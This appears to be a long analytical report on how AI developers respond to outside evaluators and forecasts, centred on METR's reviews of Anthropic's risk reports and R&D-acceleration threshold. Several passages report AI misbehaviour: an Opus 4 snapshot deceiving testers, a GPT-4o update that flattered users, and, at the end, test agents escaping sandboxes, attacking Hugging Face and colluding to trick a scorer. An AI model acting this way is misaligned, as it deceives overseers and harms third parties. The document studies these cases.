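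Anthropic employees reported a still higher figure in October 2026, when they were asked in informal emoji polls on Slack how much the company's most capable internal model sped up their own work. Their average answer was about 12 times. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and stresses that they concern personal productivity. The polls do not mean that Anthropic's models are improving 12 times as fast.

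Cotra explained how a large gain for individual workers can produce a much smaller gain for the company. A lab's models improve because it trains them with more computing power and because its researchers find better methods. AI speeds up only the search for better methods. Suppose computing power used to supply half of all progress and keeps growing as before. For total progress to double, the contribution from better methods must triple, from 0.5 to 1.5 times the original total. If computing power supplied a third, that contribution must grow by a factor of 2.5.

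Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labor and experiments matter equally, the rate at which researchers find better methods grows only with the square root of their labor, so tripling that rate takes 9 times as much labor. The labor needed then rises to perhaps 10 times, because finding ideas faster uses up the easy ones sooner. Cotra's range for the gain in labor is about 4 to 9 times.

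The same reasoning works in the other direction. If *u* is the personal speed-up and *s* is the share of earlier progress that came from computing power, overall progress accelerates by *s* + (1 − *s*)√*u*, before allowing for ideas that get harder to find:

| Source of the personal speed-up | *u* | Overall, if *s* is 1/2 | Overall, if *s* is 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood's guess, spring 2026 | 1.55 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
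| Kwa's estimate, mid-2026 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Anthropic staff, March 2026 | 4 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Anthropic staff, October 2026 | 12 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), METR estimated in November that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Cotra noted that the 12-times answer fits this estimate surprisingly well. But the agreement is weak evidence that the answer is right, because the model rests on several assumptions that nobody has measured. With slightly different assumptions, the same estimate would fit a personal speed-up of 5 or 20 times. People who had overestimated their gains by half could also have given the 12-times answer.

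The low guesses have fared worse. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood had expected an acceleration of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. METR's estimate is uncertain enough that the top of Greenblatt's range could still be correct. But if the central estimate is about right, outsiders who knew of METR's trial and adjusted for inflated self-reports adjusted too much.

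### The argument from private information

Labs have a good reason to give outsiders' judgments less weight, because labs have data that outsiders lack. A company knows how its unreleased models perform and when its employees began using them, while outsiders see a model only if and when the company releases it. Mowshowitz argues that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models in the fall of 2026 could still have claimed that progress was no faster than before, apart from one jump, but that this claim failed once the unreleased models were included.

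A lab may be least willing to share the most useful evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Readers of the public version therefore have to judge from the weaker evidence, and Anthropic would be right to give their judgment less weight than its own.

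Outside tests can also miss what a model can do. Passing a test proves that a model has an ability, but failing one may only mean that the tester used poor instructions, the wrong tools or too few attempts. If a model solves a hard problem in 20 percent of attempts, a tester who makes five attempts has a 33 percent chance of seeing no success (0.8⁵), whereas a developer who makes a hundred will almost certainly see at least one. This error makes outsiders underestimate AI, as the Forecasting Research Institute's panels did. A lab should therefore be slower to dismiss an outsider who finds a dangerous ability than one who finds none.

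By the earlier rule for weighing advice, an outsider's estimate deserves less weight when the lab has private data, but only if the lab's people interpret that data well. The programmers in METR's first trial also had private information, including their experience of every hour they had worked, and it misled them. Anthropic's employees have far more data about their company than any outsider. In March 2026 the median employee reported a gain of 4 times, but a month later the company's report on its Mythos Preview model described the acceleration as "well short of" a doubling. Both statements can be true, as the table above shows, but Kwa could not check the company's estimate because its method was not public. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether such a judgment rests on good private data.

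The argument also applies only to subjects on which a lab has such data. Anthropic knew better than outsiders how much of its code AI was writing in March 2025, but it had no such advantage in predicting how quickly banks, hospitals and small software firms would adopt AI for coding.

### What else the forecasts are for

A company's public forecasts also help it raise money and hire people. Investors will pay more for shares in a company if they believe it will soon build an AI that can do a researcher's work, and researchers may want to join before it does. A lab therefore has a reason to predict fast progress whether or not it believes the prediction.

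That reason was present when some of the statements above were made. Brown praised GPT-5.6 to a reporter covering a conference where, according to The Information, young AI researchers were lining up to meet OpenAI's recruiters. Cotra reports that Anthropic told prospective shareholders, in the filing for its stock-market listing, that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. The setting does not make either statement false. Brown's remark was unlikely to encourage anyone to apply for an internship, and a company can be sued over misleading statements in such a filing, which gives it a reason to be careful.

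It is hard to infer the direction of a lab's error from its motives, because a high estimate of AI R&D acceleration can impress investors but also oblige the company to take further precautions and strengthen calls for regulation. Brinsa recounts that Amodei cited AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI when he called on the industry to slow down in September 2026. OpenAI warned in its September announcement that overall progress would probably not keep up with its figures on code and experiments, a caveat that a company seeking only to impress would have left out.

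Outsiders have interests too. A nonprofit that warns about rapid AI progress may attract more donations when progress looks rapid. But Redwood and METR, which both study the dangers of advanced AI, underestimated progress in 2026, so that interest does not explain their mistake.

The choice of forecasts can also distort the comparison. People remember Amodei's prediction because it was bold, and bold predictions are more likely than average to be too high, just as the project with the best estimate is likely to fall short of it. Nobody has published a collection of every dated forecast that lab employees made in 2025. The labs' record might look better if it included the cautious forecasts that nobody quoted.

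### Which side to believe about what

The labs generally expected AI to master difficult tests quickly, and they have been more accurate than the outside panels. The panels gave low probabilities to results that then occurred, and their forecast for the Olympiad was far off. This comparison is only about direction, because the labs rarely published probabilities that anyone could score against the panels' figures. *AI 2027*, an outside forecast, overestimated progress, at least for 2025.

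The evidence favors outsiders on how quickly the rest of the world would adopt AI, though it rests mainly on one forecast by Amodei. The cause of his error seems likely to produce others. Programmers at an AI lab adopt its tools earlier than almost anyone, so a forecast that treats them as typical will overestimate how quickly others will adopt them.

There is little reason to trust either insiders' impressions or outside experts' guesses about how much AI speeds up a person's work. In the only trial that compared both with a good measurement, both groups thought AI sped up work that it actually slowed down. Many outsiders concluded that self-reports are far too high. That was sound for early 2025 but became a poor guide when the tools improved. Anyone who still expected a slowdown in 2026 would have been relying on evidence about older tools.

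Private data matter most for estimating how much a whole company has accelerated, and outsiders without such data underestimated it. METR changed its view after examining internal records and interviewing staff. Its estimate may be wrong, but it is the best one available, and an outside body produced it. A lab therefore has some grounds for discounting outsiders who judge its internal progress from public information, but much weaker grounds for discounting those who have seen most of the evidence it has and still disagree.

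## What did Anthropic do when METR disputed its assessments?

METR has seen far more of Anthropic's private evidence than most outsiders have. Between October 2025 and November 2026, it reviewed Anthropic's risk reports at least five times and published its disagreements. This is the best-documented exchange between an AI developer and an outside evaluator, and Anthropic's successive drafts and statements partly show how the company responded.

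### Comments on drafts

In the summer of 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot report on the "sabotage risk" from two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, meaning the risk that they would act on their own in ways that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low but not negligible. METR read drafts with and without the passages Anthropic planned to redact, and agreed with the overall conclusion in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

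Anthropic (2025) said that it had finished its main draft by August 20, sent it out for review and then edited it in response. It also asked METR and an internal group, the Stress-Testing Team, whether the redactions were appropriate. A reader who has only the edited report can't tell how much METR's comments changed it.

The next exchange is better documented. Anthropic revised its report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 within three weeks, and METR (2026) reviewed both versions, dated February 11 and March 3. It published both reviews with an appendix on the differences between them. METR expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the March version, and promised another review if the final text contained anything that materially affected its opinion.

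METR also drew on its own measurement of how long a task Opus 4.6 could complete, and on early results from several tests it had not yet released. This evidence matters because a reviewer who works only from a developer's argument is likely to share the developer's mistakes.

### A survey of sixteen people

The sharpest criticism came in May 2026. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and its less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Part of its evidence was a survey of 16 staff about what the model could do, in which the lowest available answer was "under 50%". Anthropic followed up with five respondents who had chosen a different answer, and one person never answered directly.

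METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It objected to the small sample, Anthropic's framing of the questions and the coarse answer options. It cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. The programmers in its first trial had misjudged even whether AI sped them up or slowed them down. METR also found that Anthropic had mistakenly counted one missing response as a negative one.

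The sample size alone was a serious limit. If 17 percent of a company's staff believed that a model could automate their research, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about 5 percent of the time (0.83¹⁶). Even a unanimous "no" therefore could not rule out a substantial minority who disagreed.

The answer options were a bigger problem for this conclusion. Someone who thinks the chance is 1 percent and someone who thinks it is 45 percent both have to choose "under 50%". Sixteen such answers would be compatible with a risk that is not very low. The survey would also give the same reassuring result for each new model until somebody thought the odds were at least even, so any warning would come late.

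If Anthropic questioned only the five who had given other answers, its follow-up could correct mistakes in just one direction. With 16 respondents, two or three changed answers can change the result.

METR also objected that Anthropic's argument concentrated on whether AI could fully automate research. AI could make research much faster well before that, METR argued, and the speed itself could be dangerous. METR recommended a larger survey with finer answer options, and asked Anthropic to report other kinds of evidence that would give earlier warning.

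METR wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." It would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because, since the model's release, METR's own tests had suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had done so.

Anthropic agreed to revise the report, and METR updated its review to account for the expected changes. But METR's updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* repeats the judgment that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic could fix a miscounted answer by editing a sentence, but to answer the main objection it needed evidence that it had not collected, or at least had not presented.

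### The factor of two

Anthropic's next report contained a different kind of evidence. In July 2026 the company's new Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets its capability thresholds, took effect with a revised threshold for automated AI research. According to Cotra's summary, Anthropic crosses the new threshold if it observes or expects its models to be improving twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. AI must also be a plausible cause of the increase, as opposed to more computing power or other inputs.

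AI can cross this threshold long before it does all the research by itself, so the threshold covers the case that METR had said was missing from the February argument. METR may not have caused the change. In April, before METR published its criticism, Anthropic was already comparing the effect of its Mythos Preview model with a doubling of progress.

The factor of two applies to the progress of the company's models, not the productivity of its staff. Kwa's estimate that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output therefore did not imply that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Some of his colleagues at METR also disputed the estimate.

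Anthropic published its new 186-page report on August 14. It covered the period up to July 15, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) says the report described two unreleased models that followed Claude Mythos 5. Staff were using the stronger one, Model 2, heavily to write software, generate training data and do other engineering work.

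Anthropic had become less favorable to itself in one respect, raising its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" because its models had recently carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) adds that the company did not plan to release Model 2 but was not slowing development in general.

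Anthropic's public position was that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It also said it was less confident about this than before.

The private version, which METR read, put the figure closer to 2. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR used the private report's figures to calculate the pace of research implied by one leading indicator, and got 1.97 times the old rate. It suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

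The public statement was defensible as a best guess, because a central estimate that is below 2 and probably too high means the company has most likely not crossed the threshold. But the statement left out how close the call was. If the true figure were uncertain with a standard deviation of 0.3, for example, a central estimate of 1.97 would give a 46 percent chance that it is above 2. If Anthropic lowered the estimate to 1.85 because it suspected 1.97 was too high, the chance would still be 31 percent. A reader told that research had "not yet" doubled in speed would probably guess a much lower chance.

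METR calls this an early warning threshold, and for a warning the probability matters as much as the best guess. Towns, for example, warn residents about possible floods even when the chance of flooding is below 50%.

### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR responded to the August report in two parts. The first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), appeared on October 20. It was a fairly light review based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but did not remove anything. After Anthropic commented, Jurkovic and colleagues made small changes, mostly to the wording, and kept all their conclusions.

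The second part was much more ambitious. From August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they used about fifteen interviews and internal data on test results, training compute, staff numbers and use of AI. They did not ask to try the unreleased models. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

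METR published its findings on November 5. It compared Anthropic's progress since October 2025 with its progress between March 2024 and October 2025, using the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many tests.

| Basis of the estimate | Recent rate of progress as a multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval for that analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 |
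| Other ways of analyzing the same index | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The confidence interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because it allows for error in each model's score but not for the choice of which models to include. The estimate also depends on how the difficulty of the test questions is distributed, which nobody can observe directly. Suppose Anthropic's best model gained 10 points on the index in one year and 19 in the next, an acceleration by a factor of 1.9. If the hardest questions are closer together in difficulty than the index assumes, those 19 points might represent only as much improvement as 11 of the earlier points, and the factor would be 1.1. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions it tried fitted the data about equally well.

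Including models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4, and METR offered two explanations. The index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would make the later improvement look too large. Or other companies may do more than Anthropic to tune their models for tests. Anthropic had also gone through a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which made later progress look faster by comparison. Its newest models were approaching the maximum score on many tests, so the tests could not measure further progress well.

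Other evidence, from the newest unreleased models, made a lasting acceleration more plausible than a single jump. METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It based its overall judgment partly on evidence beyond the index, much of which Anthropic redacted. METR's team was not unanimous, and METR noted that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

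METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, while other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried many more. That change would not show up in any test score. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) highlights METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would stop research from accelerating further over the next year.

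The same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) returned to the disputed statement in the August report. It agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had on July 15 was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Anthropic's private assessment was nearly the same as METR's. In both documents, a factor above 2 was plausible and the best estimate was close to 2. METR was really disputing what Anthropic had told the public.

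### Did Anthropic cross its own threshold?

After reading METR's assessment, Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the project and did not see the redacted evidence. METR found that the rate was "around twice" the old one and that AI caused most of the increase, which seems to satisfy both of Anthropic's conditions. There are two reasons to hesitate before accepting Cotra's conclusion.

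METR used a different baseline from the one in Anthropic's policy. It compared recent progress with the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy's threshold refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If that rate was higher than METR's average, recent progress is a smaller multiple of the policy's baseline than of METR's.

It is also unclear how much of the acceleration AI must cause. Under Cotra's summary, AI need only be a plausible explanation for it. A stricter reader might count only AI's contribution. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, AI alone raised the rate to 1.72 times the old one (1 + 0.8 × 0.9).

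The table applies these readings to METR's main estimate and to the two ends of its confidence interval. The faster earlier rate, 10 percent above METR's average, is an assumption.

| How one reads the threshold | Low end | Main estimate | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| All progress, METR's comparison period | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| Only the part due to AI | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| All progress, faster earlier rate | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
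| Only the part due to AI, faster earlier rate | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.2 |

On the main estimate, Anthropic's figure is below 2 on every reading, although on the first it is so close that the difference means little. At the high end, it is above 2 on every reading, so the public numbers don't settle the matter. METR based its judgment that the rate had about doubled partly on evidence outside the index, which readers can't check.

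The choice of reading could matter more as the numbers rise. If Anthropic ever reports that it is at 2.1 by one reading and 1.8 by another, whichever one it picks afterward will be hard to believe. It could avoid this by stating now which earlier period counts as the fastest and how it will separate AI's contribution from that of new staff.

### Anthropic's replies

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and the officer responsible for its scaling policy, responded in a post on X, which the Associated Press reported and Brinsa quotes. He agreed with many of METR's findings. He accepted that AI was making the company's research faster, but said it was "hard to say exactly how much". He conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder for outsiders to check, but defended them by saying that the missing details had commercial value and might help competitors speed up. METR recorded Anthropic's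 reasoning without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

Anthropic made its other statement in November, in the filing for its share offering, the same week as METR's assessment. In August it had told the public that it had not reached the threshold. Now it told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. This is much closer to METR's view, but "imminently" still implies that Anthropic had not yet reached the threshold, while METR thought it might have done so by mid-July.

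Anthropic's own estimates were already rising, so it could have made that shift from its own data, without any influence from METR. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before he wrote, and about 1.7 times in the system card for a Haiku model. METR's 1.9 came from adding the more recent unreleased models. By the time of the filing, Anthropic's staff had also been using stronger models for several more months.

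### Discounting or disagreement

The weight of advice is not a useful measure in the dispute over the threshold. Anthropic's estimate was just below 2 and METR's was about 2, so Anthropic had almost no distance to move and cannot have given METR's number too little weight.

Anthropic also chose the August wording before METR criticized it, so it could not have been discounting that criticism when it made the choice. The difference between the private and public versions is closer to what the Challenger commission found at NASA, where the stated uncertainty shrank as information moved toward the people who had to rely on it. The resemblance is limited, because Anthropic gave the full version to the evaluator most likely to object.

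Between May and August, after METR had told Anthropic what was wrong with its assessments, Anthropic did two things METR had asked for. It assessed acceleration short of full automation in its August report. It also included in the private report at least one leading indicator that METR could use to calculate an acceleration, which came to 1.97. Two days before the August report came out, METR's staff began an eleven-week investigation of the same question. Whatever Anthropic's reasons, it would hardly have given METR that indicator if it had wanted to ignore METR.

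However, Anthropic stopped one part of that investigation, in which METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. That timing makes it less likely that the company was hiding a bad finding, though Anthropic presumably had some idea of what the figures would be.

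The redactions are harder to interpret, because an honest company and a defensive one might well have removed the same pages. McCandlish's reason is serious, since METR and Anthropic both think faster AI research can be dangerous, and publishing instructions for it could add to the danger. But the redactions also keep outsiders from testing whether Anthropic's estimates are too low.

The changed threshold also deserves some suspicion, since Anthropic revised it in July and reported in August that it was slightly below the new one. Changing a standard so that a failure becomes a pass is one sign of a defensive organization. But the revision also gave METR a number to check. A vague standard about "automating research" would not have done that, and it would have better suited an organization that wanted to avoid admitting failure.

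The record suggests that Anthropic responded to METR's criticisms, even when it disagreed, more than it discounted them. But nearly all the changes METR obtained were to what Anthropic wrote, measured or disclosed, and none required the company to delay a model or give up an experiment. An organization can accept criticism of its documents fairly easily. The record doesn't show whether Anthropic would accept a finding that set back development by several months, because METR agreed that the risk was low or very low.

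### The cost of publishing

Every criticism in this exchange depended on something Anthropic had chosen to reveal. METR could find the miscounted survey answer because it had the survey results, and it could compare the private and public wording because it had both. If a developer doesn't publish its estimate of how much AI is accelerating its research, outsiders can't find a 0.03 error in it.

Simply counting errors would favor secretive companies. Suppose one developer makes 40 claims that outsiders can check and gets 5 percent wrong, while another makes 5 and gets 20 percent wrong. Critics would find two errors at the first company and one at the second, even though the first company's error rate is a quarter of the second's.

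In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz writes that he at first doubted the periodic reports would be useful, but changed his mind after reading the August one because Anthropic disclosed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it did not have to. He had expected mistakes at least as bad as the ones he found, but had not expected the company to admit to them. He gives Anthropic credit for this, provided it was not silently leaving out the worst.

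Outside access matters most under that condition. METR read the unredacted text and could tell the public where redactions affected its conclusions, so it could at least detect some omissions that Mowshowitz could not. It could not do the same for the division of computing power, because Anthropic withdrew that subject before METR had an answer.

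## How have AI developers responded to other outside findings?

METR and Anthropic argued mostly about the evidence and wording in Anthropic's reports. Outsiders have sometimes asked developers for more than changes to a report, and in 2025 one advised Anthropic not to deploy a model.

### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it hired Apollo Research to test an early snapshot of the model for deception and sabotage. In most of the tests, Apollo told the model to pursue some goal "at any cost" and put it in a fictional situation where deceiving people would help. The snapshot deceived people more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied, and it sometimes kept up the deception when Apollo asked follow-up questions. Apollo didn't think it was capable enough to cause a catastrophe this way, but still wrote, "we advise against deploying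 this model either internally or externally."

Anthropic published this advice in the model's system card, and Fortune (2025) reported it. The company agreed that Apollo's results largely matched what its own staff had seen, and called the increase over its previous model "highly concerning". But it attributed most of the behavior to a fault it had not yet fixed when Apollo ran the tests. It said the snapshot too readily followed harmful instructions in its system prompt, the text that sets up a conversation. Anthropic also noted that the scenarios were artificial, with toy company names such as "SocialMedia Co."

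Anthropic then released a later version. It had no Apollo test results for that version, but based on similar scenarios it had explored itself, it believed the model now behaved roughly like others already in use.

Anthropic therefore did not release the snapshot that Apollo had warned about, and its explanation of the fault is plausible. Its evidence that it had fixed the fault is weaker, because Anthropic ran the later checks and judged the results itself. Repeating the old tests might not have been enough, since a model trained to behave well in one set of scenarios may pass them without having changed much elsewhere, so the best check would have been new scenarios from Apollo. Anthropic's reply also didn't address Apollo's advice about internal use.

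### The reviews of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. Anyone can download and retrain such models, and the developer can't take them back, so OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous somebody else could make them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained versions of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity and then compared them with other models. OpenAI was testing whether these versions would reach "High", a capability threshold in its safety policy.

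METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed the method before the release. By the count in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), they made 22 recommendations and the company acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had marked as highly urgent. METR (2025) published its own count for the 17 recommendations it had made:

| Kind of recommendation | Made | Implemented |
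|---|---|---|
| Better ways to draw out the model's abilities | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |
| All | 17 | 8 |
| Highly urgent ones among these | 6 | 5 |

OpenAI put METR's total at nine, probably because it included one recommendation that METR considered only partly addressed. Another mismatch is harder to explain. If METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations and marked 6 of them urgent, at most 11 could have been urgent overall, because the other reviewers made only 5. OpenAI may have merged overlapping advice before counting.

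The overall share is a poor measure of how seriously OpenAI took the reviewers, because the recommendations differed in importance. By METR's count, OpenAI implemented 5 of the 6 urgent ones but only 3 of the other 11. That pattern would be unlikely if OpenAI dismissed outside advice in general. OpenAI also gave METR reasons for each recommendation it declined.

Some of the urgent requests were easy to meet, such as clarifying what resources an attacker was assumed to have, but others required new work. METR asked for further checks on ProtocolQA, an OpenAI biology test in which a model has to find what is wrong with a laboratory procedure. OpenAI's judgment depended heavily on this test because it was the only one of four biology tests on which an earlier OpenAI model, o3, had not already beaten the expert baseline. An earlier version of the test had overstated how well models performed,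 and OpenAI reran every model on a corrected version. It also trained gpt-oss on material closer to the test, so that a low score was less likely to reflect poor preparation.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High capability. METR did not judge whether releasing gpt-oss was wise. OpenAI had asked METR only about the method, and only for advice it could carry out within 14 business days.

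OpenAI did not fully adopt one urgent recommendation, which was to publish clear criteria for High. The company replied that it used "a holistic process". When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risks, but it did not share them or its reasons for them. Outsiders therefore can't tell what result, if any, would have stopped the release.

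Developers have legitimate reasons not to set such a threshold publicly. Tests go out of date, and a number chosen for one test may be meaningless for its replacement. METR acknowledged this difficulty and suggested that developers update their thresholds regularly but share them with the public or outside reviewers before running the tests.

### The critique of evaluation reports

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, had made a similar complaint some months earlier using only public documents. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) examined how OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued that their models were not too dangerous. The companies published test results but usually didn't explain why those results indicated safety. OpenAI, for example, didn't explain why it thought o3 was not capable enough to be dangerous despite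 its strong biology results. Google DeepMind reported six multiple-choice biology tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro without comparing the model's scores with people's.

Stein-Perlman also argued that companies underestimated their models by testing them badly. Anthropic scored one of its models at 0.21 on part of a set of AI research tasks, while METR had scored the same model at 0.51. Anthropic cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better methods, the success rate on one set of tasks rose from 5 to 100 percent. Stein-Perlman argued that Meta's tests could not have shown that its model was safe, but did not think the model was dangerous.

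Google DeepMind did revise one such figure. It had reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, counting a single attempt, and later recalculated it with several attempts and got about 0.72. If the score were a simple success rate, eight independent attempts would be enough to produce this change, since 1 − 0.85⁸ is about 0.73. Neither figure is wrong, but the second is more relevant to a user who can try several times and keep the best answer. Stein-Perlman does not claim that outside criticism prompted the revision.

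No commenter on the essay claims to be replying for a company. One reader defended the companies' conclusions, arguing that a model can beat experts on a test and still be of little practical help, because real work requires long memory and continuous learning that tests don't. That may be right. Stein-Perlman wanted the companies themselves to give this kind of explanation and to describe what results would change their minds.

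### Grades from the Future of Life Institute

Pressure for clearer thresholds continued in 2026. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, grades AI companies twice a year. For the July edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to June 3. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta got a D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The index recommends measurable thresholds for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and quantitative ones for Anthropic.

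Anthropic's new threshold for AI research, a doubling of the pace of progress, took effect the same month. The index can hardly have caused this change, which was already under way, but the change shows that a developer can state such a threshold without revealing anything about how its models work. But the reviewers criticized Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping earlier pledges to pause development on their own if they approached specified dangers.

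The letter grades depend on who gives them, so a company could reasonably give little weight to its grade. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several panel members share its concerns. The specific recommendations are easier to judge on their merits, because whether a company has an independent audit of its safety policy is a matter of fact.

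Mistral, a French company, disputed the index in writing. It told Axios that the method penalizes open models, whose users can build in the safety controls they need, and that letting a handful of companies decide in private what is safe is also risky. The argument about scoring open models is legitimate and might explain a low mark on safety tests, but not why Mistral had not published a full safety framework, which was the index's first recommendation to the company.

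xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did not answer the institute's survey, and neither did Alibaba, DeepSeek or Mistral. When reporters asked xAI about the previous edition, in December 2025, they received what The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) described as an apparently automated response: "Legacy media lies." Google DeepMind promised to "continue to innovate on safety and governance at pace with capabilities", which does not address any particular finding. The other companies the newspaper contacted, including Meta, did not immediately respond.

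Five companies completed the 2026 survey: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai. Five had also taken part in the December edition. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) called that participation a win for transparency. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was already influencing discussions inside the companies. He has an interest in believing this, and no company has confirmed it.

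The survey explains why there are so few cases from Google and Meta to examine. Outsiders can't check whether either company followed advice that hasn't been published. Google DeepMind reported that outside groups, including Apollo Research, had tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Google publishes only its own high-level summary of such findings and has the final say over what it includes. Meta named eight outside organizations and the subjects they had worked on, but didn't say what they had advised.

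### A warning from OpenAI's own testers

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had raised concerns before the release. Their warning was internal, so it isn't evidence of how the company treats outsiders, but it does show that OpenAI gave other evidence more weight.

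According to OpenAI, the testers were concerned about changes in tone and style, and some thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but they had not identified flattery as the problem. The company's standard test results generally looked good, though none of its release tests specifically measured flattery. In A/B tests, where some users got the new version and others kept the old one, those who got the new version seemed to like it. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news article on the episode, reports that these results persuaded OpenAI to go ahead.

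An A/B test was a poor way to settle the testers' doubts because people often enjoy being flattered, so the flattery that made the model worse could also raise its score. OpenAI's other evidence seemed to agree with the A/B test but did not measure flattery. The only evidence against the update was a vague feeling from a few experts, and it is easy to see why OpenAI overrode it. After the complaints, OpenAI withdrew the update and promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to train its models away from flattery.

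### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to do this; they were looking for ways to pass a difficult test, parts of which may have been impossible. They shared what they learned on an improvised message board.

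Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on July 19, connected it to Hugging Face on July 20, and announced its involvement on July 21. It then let METR and Redwood Research investigate.

Two METR staff and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, according to the opening of their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (reproduced by beSpacific, 2026). OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of what agents had done, including the agents' written reasoning. Greenblatt (2026), under the same title, reports that about 1,200 agents had used the message board to help one another cheat and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common reason was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

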